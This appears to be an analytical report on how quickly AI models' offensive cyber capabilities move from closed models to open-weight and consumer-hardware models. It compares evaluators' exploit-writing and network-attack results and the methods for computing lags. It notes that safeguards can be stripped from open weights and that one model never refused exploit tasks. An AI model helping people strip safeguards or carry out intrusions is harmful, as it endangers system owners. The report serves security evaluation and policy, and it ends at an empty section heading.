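# How quickly offensive cyber capabilities reach AI models that run on consumer hardware

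## The capabilities, the models and the hardware

Offensive cyber capabilities are the skills that let an AI model break into computer systems: finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, and moving through a network from one machine to the next. So far, the strongest of these skills have appeared first in models that run only on their developers' servers. Models that anyone can download have caught up some months later, and models small enough for a home computer later still. The length of this delay matters because developers can monitor and restrict how people use a model on their own servers, but nobody can do this for a copy running on a stranger's computer.

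Exploit writing in 2026 illustrates the sequence. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. On 7 April, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is unusually good at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations that defend important software.

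On 14 August the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and about two weeks later it released the model for anyone to download. Anthropic's researchers tested it, and by late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models of this kind had "now arrived". Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, tabulates their results. On one exploit-writing test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview, a closed model, in 56. GLM-5.3 became available for download a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

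There is no date yet for when exploit-writing will reach home computers. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best AI performance within a year or less. If exploit-writing kept to that schedule, it would reach a gaming PC by about April 2027. It may take longer, because the finding concerns AI performance in general and a small model could lag further on a skill this demanding.

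### Models, tokens and harnesses

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters for that model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model as a service that customers send requests to. Anyone with enough hardware can run or modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights.

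Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Tokens per second measure how fast a model runs, and total tokens measure how much work it may do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a short puzzle and 100 million for a run against a simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full network run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. A model's score depends partly on its token limit. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

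On its own, a model only produces text. To attack or defend anything, it needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, so that the model can try something, see the result and try again. A model working in this loop is called an agent. The harness can be simple. Carlini and colleagues put the target program in an isolated container, started Anthropic's ordinary coding tool running Mythos Preview, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking for a security flaw. No human intervened after that for almost all of the flaws they report.

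Harnesses also work with different models, so someone who downloads a stronger model can use it in tools that already exist. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's cyber tests in that same Anthropic coding tool. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that success rates for one existing hacking harness, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025.

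### Four kinds of cyber task

A capture-the-flag puzzle is a deliberately vulnerable system with a secret string, the flag, hidden inside it. The model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a human would need to solve them, from a technically minded beginner to an expert with ten or more years in the field. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time. However, each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real intrusion requires many skills in sequence.

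In flaw-finding, the model searches a program's code for a security weakness. It succeeds if the weakness is real, which usually means that the program crashes on demand. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. A previously unknown flaw like this is called a zero-day. CyberGym, a common benchmark, has 1,507 easier tasks in which the model gets the source code and a short description of a flaw that an open-source project has since fixed, and has to reproduce the flaw. Carlini and colleagues point out that when a test uses old flaws, the model may simply have memorized the answer from its training text, which is impossible with a zero-day.

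Exploit-writing starts from a known flaw, or from the published fix for one, and succeeds if the resulting program works, for instance by running the attacker's code on the target or reading its files. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day once it is public but some machines still lack the fix. Exploit-writing was the skill that worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) singles out Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

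Exploit-writing scores need careful interpretation because a model may complete only part of an exploit. ExploitBench, the test with the 410 attempts, covers 41 tasks, and the US standards agency NIST presents its results as a series of milestones toward a full exploit. Z.ai reports a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, which includes partial progress. Anthropic's 50 successes in 410 attempts, or about 12 percent, include only complete exploits. Both scores can be right because they measure different things.

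The last kind is the multi-step network attack. The model starts with a foothold in a cyber range, a simulated network, and succeeds when it reaches the end of the attack chain, typically control of the whole network. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average; Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The range has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 separate scenarios from the security firm Irregular at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though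 "at least once" is a more lenient standard than an average over attempts.

Models gain these skills at different times, so a single date for "hacking" would hide the differences. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, where its success rate was near zero. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is similarly uneven. It scores 84.5 percent on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.6 of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, but its 54.4 on ExploitBench is well below that model's 76.5.

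### Two tiers of consumer hardware

A model needs its parameters in fast memory to run at a useful speed. Memory usually limits home users before processor speed does.

The lower tier of consumer hardware is a computer with one gaming graphics card that has 24 to 32 GB of its own memory. The upper tier is a personal computer with roughly 64 to 128 GB of memory shared between the main processor and the graphics processor. An upper-tier computer can hold a much larger model, but fewer people own one. A result on the upper tier does not show what is possible on the lower tier.

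GLM-5.3 is far too large for either. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 753 GB, which would require 24 of the largest gaming cards to hold. Even at half a byte, they need about 377 GB. Models of this size run on servers with many linked data-centre cards. Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but most people who use one will rent such a server or pay a hosting company because they can't run it at home.

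Z.ai has also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A programmer's blog post, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, describes it as a model for stock consumer hardware and puts the cost of a suitable machine at $5,000 to $15,000. The post cites one test that reached around 20 tokens per second on an Nvidia card costing about $6,000, and it recommends a 256 GB Apple desktop starting at around $9,500. A determined individual could afford either, but both are above the tiers just defined. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs 160 GB, too much for a 128 GB computer. Storing the parameters less precisely might make it fit, with some loss of quality. The programmer has no cyber scores for GLM-5.3-Flash and only guesses that they would be equal to GLM-5.3's or a bit lower.

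### Five dates in the history of a capability

A capability's spread can be broken into five dates. The table applies them to exploit-writing at the level of Mythos Preview.

| Date | What has to happen | Exploit-writing at Mythos Preview's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown privately | The developer sees the skill in its own tests | About March 2026 |
| Offered as a closed service | People outside the company can use it | 7 April 2026, for selected partners |
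| Matched by open weights | A downloadable model reaches the same score | Late August 2026, very nearly |
| Matched on consumer hardware | A model that fits one of the two tiers reaches the same score | No date yet |
| Used in attacks | Someone uses the skill against a real victim | Uncertain |

The second date is imprecise, because one company can restrict a skill while another sells a product that has it. Anthropic (2026) launched its restricted programme, Project Glasswing, with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and later opened it to security teams that apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Happe and colleagues describe as comparable to Mythos, in the same month as the Mythos announcement.

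The third date depends on the test. GLM-5.3 fell slightly short of Mythos Preview on two tests. It came within a few successes on ExploitBench, and it scored 4 percent to Mythos Preview's 6 percent on a second Anthropic test, which requires complete control of a program's execution in 100 open-source tasks. The gap is larger on Epoch AI's cyber index, a broader measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds GLM-5.3 level on that index with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would place its abilities around the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Calculating such a lag from benchmark scores is a separate problem.

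The fifth date need not come last. Abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show that attackers also use closed models, mostly to speed up familiar work. Happe and colleagues date the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model to July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3 came out. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such cases show that AI took part, but not that the attack needed the newest skill. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, finds it similarly hard to draw conclusions from the critical flaws and thefts that people began calling "Black October", because the cryptocurrency industry had suffered large thefts long before and another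 one is poor evidence of a change.

### Why the intervals matter

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. While only closed models have a skill, defenders with access to them can look for flaws that attackers will later be able to find with open models. Partners in Project Glasswing did this in the months after April and found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

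Finding software flaws is quicker than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Once a fix is finished, the delay before it reaches people's machines is called the patch gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* notes that even Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to get a patch to 90 percent of registered devices. During that time the fix is public, and *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls it a roadmap to the flaw.

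Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant patch. In its 2026 tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. By October the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had it attack six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet shipped to users. Every repair made during the preparation period therefore also shows attackers where to look, and the period helps only to the extent that people install the repairs before those attackers get a capable model.

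Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back. The company behind a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, tighten its filters when someone gets around them, or withdraw the model. AISI's researchers note that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options, because people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines where nobody is watching. This permanence is also part of what honest users value, since no provider can alter or discontinue a model they depend on. Z.ai spent the two weeks before the release on safety tests with vetted security partners. Since then, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in a single month, many of them probably repeats, and 37 compressed versions. If Z.ai deleted the page, the copies people have already downloaded would still work.

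## How a lag is calculated from benchmark scores

Because nobody can recall published weights, the day a developer releases them is the natural end point for measuring a lag. The starting point is the day a closed model first reached the same score. For a given test and a score s, let C(s) be the first date on which a closed model scored at least s, and let O(s) be the first date on which an open-weight model did. The lag at that score is

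L(s) = O(s) − C(s)

For consumer hardware, H(s) takes the place of O(s). It is the first date on which a downloadable model that fits one of the two hardware tiers scores at least s. The consumer lag then has two parts, the wait for any open-weight model and the further wait for one small enough to run at home:

H(s) − C(s) = [O(s) − C(s)] + [H(s) − O(s)]

A lag is therefore specific to one score on one test. A figure such as "four months behind" is either an average of the lags at many scores or the lag at one chosen score, and that choice can change the figure by months.

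### One model, 64 and 93 days behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates lag using the Progress Index, a general measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, scores 337. The first publicly available closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind. Neither score had changed, but the second figure counts up to the current date, which added 29 days.

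The 64-day figure is L(337), which is fixed. The 93-day figure is the age of the best open-weight score, meaning how long ago closed models were at that level. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears and then drops, so it is much lower just after a big release than just before the next one.

Raschka's other example is Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which scores 323. Its weights came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June. That is the lag for American open-weight models only, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed 323 on 4 November. For open-weight models of any origin, the lag at 323 is at most 148 days.

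This also means that Kimi's 64-day lag is the shortest of several that the model ended on the same day. A strong open model passes many scores at once when it is released, and closed models reached the lower ones earlier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, counts all of these lags. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between a closed model crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed the previous September, and each crossing counted as a lag of 4.3 months. One of the lags that Kimi K2.5 ended was about ten months, although the model as a whole was less far behind than that.

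### Which dates count

Developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July. Raschka gives a lag of 95 days for this model, which matches the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to the weights date. Counting to the service launch instead gives 84 days. The weights date is better for questions about misuse, because until then Moonshot could still monitor and ban users.

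The choice of starting date usually matters more. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For exploit-writing at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the lag could be measured from Anthropic's private tests in about March 2026, from partner access on 7 April, or, under Raschka's rule, from the later date when anyone could first buy access to a closed model at that level. All three are reasonable, but partner access is the most useful for judging how long defenders had to prepare.

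Dates of private use are hard to use because a model changes during testing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Giving the stronger version's scores the early version's date would overstate the lag. However, an article on the website Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*, argues that American companies take months to release their models and that Chinese laboratories spend those months improving their benchmark scores. Comparing public release dates therefore makes the Chinese laboratories look closer than they are.

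A lag between release dates is also weak evidence about any particular attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the time an attacker needs to obtain a good enough substitute through any channel, and from the date of an actual attack.

### Putting many tests on one scale

No single test can measure the lag for long. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years before the best models score near the maximum. That period can be shorter in cyber. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Evaluators therefore have to combine several tests to compare a 2024 model with a 2026 model.

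The calculation uses item response theory, a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Two students who never answered the same question can still be placed on one scale if other students answered questions from both exams.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which is part of NIST, uses the simplest version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

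p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by the same factor on every task. CAISI's charts scale ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and a gain of 100 points multiplies them by the fourth root of ten, about 1.8. How much the chance of success rises depends on what it was before the gain.

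| Chance of success before | After gaining 100 points | After gaining 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16% | 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI also used item response theory to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's full capture-the-flag score, 32 percent, because it had results for only some of the tasks. Such estimates are less reliable if the model is unusually good or bad at the missing tasks.

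Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and adds a third quantity, a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. A steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but it is nearly useless for comparing models far above or below its difficulty, because they all score close to 100 or 0 percent. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent.

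The size of a point is a convention. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the result to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A lag in days avoids most of this problem because it depends only on the order in which models passed a level, which stretching the scale does not change.

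It still assumes that one number can describe a model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* models four abilities instead of one because benchmark scores seem to reflect more than one ability. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber, and the choice of scale changes the lag. CAISI places GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 on general ability, but with one from February 2026 on cyber.

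### Time horizons

Another way to measure ability is in human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. He gave each task the time a human expert would need, ran every model on the tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. The curve falls as tasks get longer. The point where it crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. If h is that horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

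p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β controls how sharply success drops. This is item response theory again, with human time standing in for difficulty.

In mid-2025 Peters found that the best models had a horizon of six minutes, using his own estimates of how long the tasks take people. Lyptus Research, the group he later formed, repeated the work with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that two closed models had horizons of about three hours by early 2026.

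AISI uses a stricter success threshold of 80 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task times come from timed attempts by human experts for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest.

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed easily at others that take people a long time. It also depends on which people are timed. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used open hacking contests, where teams ranged from casual players to professionals, and the estimated horizon changed with the share of top teams counted as experts. This affects a lag less than it affects the horizons themselves. If the experts were all twice as slow, every model's horizon would double, but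 the date on which an open model matched a closed one would stay the same.

The usual way to convert a difference in horizons into months is to multiply the number of doublings between the two models by the doubling time. The result depends on which estimate of the doubling time is used. If a closed model's horizon is four times as long as an open model's, the gap is two doublings. AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling would make the lag 16 months, while its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months would make it about 9. METR's software data also gave a doubling time of about three months when only 2024 models were included, but 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025.

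### Token budgets

The token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write, may affect its time horizon more than any other single adjustment. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found. An evaluator who gave a closed model the larger budget and an open model the smaller one could therefore measure a ten-month lag even if the two models were equally capable.

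Some of the increase may come from luck rather than the tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, states that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model therefore got a second chance at tasks it had failed by bad luck, while its lucky successes counted without being repeated. But luck alone is unlikely to have more than tripled the horizon.

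AISI says its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their horizon. CAISI gave models a budget of 1 million tokens on its capture-the-flag tasks, counting input tokens for less than output tokens, and capped ExploitBench runs at 300 messages per task. Because test conditions differ, a lag should be calculated from one evaluator's scores.

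Within one evaluator's tests, the token budget affects the lag only if it helps some models more than others. On short tasks, it seems to make little difference. When AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. On simulated networks, though, AISI found that larger budgets help recent models disproportionately, so a low limit there could make the newest closed models' lead look smaller than it is.

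### Why points do not convert neatly into months

Dividing the gap in scores by the average speed of progress can give a different lag from matching dates. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Dividing 8 by 14 gives 0.57 years, or about 7 months. When Epoch AI matched dates over the same five months, it got an average lag of 4 months.

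Part of the difference comes from what counts as a match. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. An open model could therefore match with a lower score, as long as it was not clearly worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to 6 months.

Uneven progress also affects the calculated lag. The frontier rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, then by more than 11 points over the next six and a half months, or about 21 points a year. An open-weight model that was 8 points behind in spring 2026 trailed by points that closed models had gained unusually fast, so the average of 14 points a year overstates its lag.

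The 8-point gap and the rate of 14 points a year also come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as results come in, and between May and September the score of GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.35 to 161.71 while GPT-5 stayed at 150. On the September scores, the average gap for January to May is about 9 points, or nearly 8 months at 14 points a year. Using the same scale for both numbers therefore slightly increases the disagreement with the matched dates.

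GLM-5.2 is a cleaner example because all its numbers come from the September version. When Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, it scored 152.0 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Dividing the 10.5-point difference by 14 points per year gives a lag of 9 months. The first closed model to reach 152.0 was Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 210 days before GLM-5.2, so the lag measured by dates was about 7 months.

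Dividing the gap in points by average progress is especially unreliable after a sudden jump. On Epoch AI's separate cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. When such a model arrives, the gap widens immediately and the calculation adds several months of lag, even though no open-weight model has become worse and every lag measured up to then is unchanged. The wider gap shows how much further open models have to go, but not how quickly they will get there.

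### Scores that no open model has reached

The most recent closed scores usually have no open match yet, and they are the ones people most want to know about. On 3 December, the highest closed score on the Progress Index was 368 and the highest open one was 337. For every score in between, O(s) does not exist yet. If today's date is T, the data establish only that

L(s) > T − C(s)

Statisticians call such data censored. When a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, for example, the researchers know that those patients survived to the end of the trial, but not how long they will live.

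The lag for exploit-writing on consumer hardware is censored in this way. By 3 December 2026, 240 days had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no model that fits a gaming card or a 128 GB computer had a known score at its level. The lag was therefore at least 240 days, provided that nobody had overlooked a suitable model. Small models get fewer cyber tests than large ones, so one might reach that level weeks before anyone measures it.

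Leaving out censored scores, the levels that open models have not yet matched, makes the average lag look too short. Suppose closed models reached ten new levels in the past year, and open models matched the four easiest after three months each. The average of the completed lags is three months, but the other six may take a year. Treating those six lags as if they ended today is also wrong, because it assumes that open models will catch up immediately. Survival analysis uses the time elapsed so far as a lower bound for each unfinished lag.

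*How far behind are open models* avoids the problem by dating each lag to the release of the open model that ended it, so its figure for any month covers the lags that ended that month. This makes past and present figures comparable, but they do not predict how long today's unmatched scores will stay unmatched, which a forecast needs.

### Error bars and worn-out tests

Scores are estimates, and small errors in them can move a lag by weeks or months. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 percent interval of 150.2 to 154.0. If its true score were 150.2, the first closed model to match it would be GPT-5 Pro, and the lag would be 252 days. If it were 154.0, the first match would be GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag would be 187 days. This range of about two months treats the closed models' scores as exact, although they have similar intervals. The lag also changes in jumps because it is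 always measured from a model's release date.

Some errors bias the lag in a known direction. The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than usual to have had a lucky run, and evaluators tend to test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early. This lengthens the lag. Outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them with subtle faults, which also lengthens it. Training towards public benchmarks shortens it. In *How far behind are open models*, the lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because developers of open models train more heavily towards the public ones.

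Saturated tests also shorten the calculated lag. Once the best closed models score near the maximum, further progress no longer shows in their scores, so a less capable open-weight model can appear to match a recent closed one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar scores on several of the tests first used to compare them. On ExploitBench, where both had room to improve, CAISI measured 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

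The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100 percent. In CyberGym, Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of the flaw descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. ExploitGym estimates that 60 to 70 percent of its 898 real flaws allow an attacker to run code, so Epoch AI treats 65 percent as a perfect score. A model that scores 60 percent there has almost no room to raise its score, so a much better later model could score about the same.

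## The lag from closed models to the best open-weight models

In 2026, the best open-weight models reached a given level of cyber skill about four to seven months after closed models did. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI each measured the lag with different tests and got similar results. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is weaker.

### What the evaluators measured

AISI's comparison from July 2026 has the most detailed published design. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites or breaking cryptography. Eighteen tasks are for beginners, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 are for experts. Every model had five attempts at each task, with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI compared the models' average success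 rates.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. The upper end comes from a simulated corporate network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the network was more than seven months. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for cyber even when it was new.

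CAISI used a different method and reached almost the same result for GLM-5.2. It fitted a single scale of cyber capability to four benchmarks: ExploitBench, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles called CTF-Archive, and two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 on this scale. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days, or a little over four months.

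ExploitBench and CTF-Archive could understate the lag because both are public, and developers can train towards public tests. In CAISI's software tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in software. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78 percent. If GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness in cyber, public benchmarks could miss it. However, AISI's agreement, based on a different set of tasks, makes a large hidden weakness less likely.

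Kimi K3 came out too late to be included in either study. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models, but does not convert the gap into months. Its rating on the combined scale is based only on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. The rating therefore has a wider error margin than the other models' ratings and mostly reflects exploit-writing.

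In September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. In Epoch AI's October estimate, Barry puts the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. This lag looks longer than the one AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2, but the comparison depends on the date from which the months are counted back.

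If the lag is measured from GLM-5.3's release in late August, the model matched closed models from about February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. However, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the same result as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. The lag at release would then be about four and a half to five and a half months. This second reading fits the other evidence better, because under the first, GLM-5.3 would have matched the same closed models as GLM-5.2 despite being much better at writing exploits.

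The most recent estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones and tested both models on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, though neither completed the hardest network. The lag was therefore between four and just over five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

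| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, during 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Internal tests similar to those of July 2026 | Not published | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
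| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models of February, or of March to April | 6 to 7 months, or about 5 if counted back from October |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

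### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tasks, because models are uneven across cyber skills. According to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5, a closed model only two or three months older, at identifying flaws on CyberGym but trailed it on other cyber tests. On CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 had no measurable lag. A combined index averages these differences, so its result depends on how many tests of each kind it includes.

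The measured lag also depends on how evaluators run the models. AISI did not tune its setup to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and it expects its scores to slightly understate what they can do. Someone who downloads a model and spends weeks improving the harness could get better results, which would make the real lag shorter than the measured one.

CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests, and the public cannot turn them off. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but it does not show what an ordinary attacker could get from each model. GLM-5.2 never refused to continue on the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. A weaker open-weight model may already be more useful to an attacker who cannot get past a closed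 model's filters.

Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, but its lag on exploit-writing may be longer than it would have been without the reduction. A measured lag therefore does not always show how quickly a laboratory could have caught up.

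Evaluation takes time, which shortens the warning defenders get. CAISI (2026) finished evaluating GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July, 31 days after the model became available to download.

### Whether the lag has narrowed

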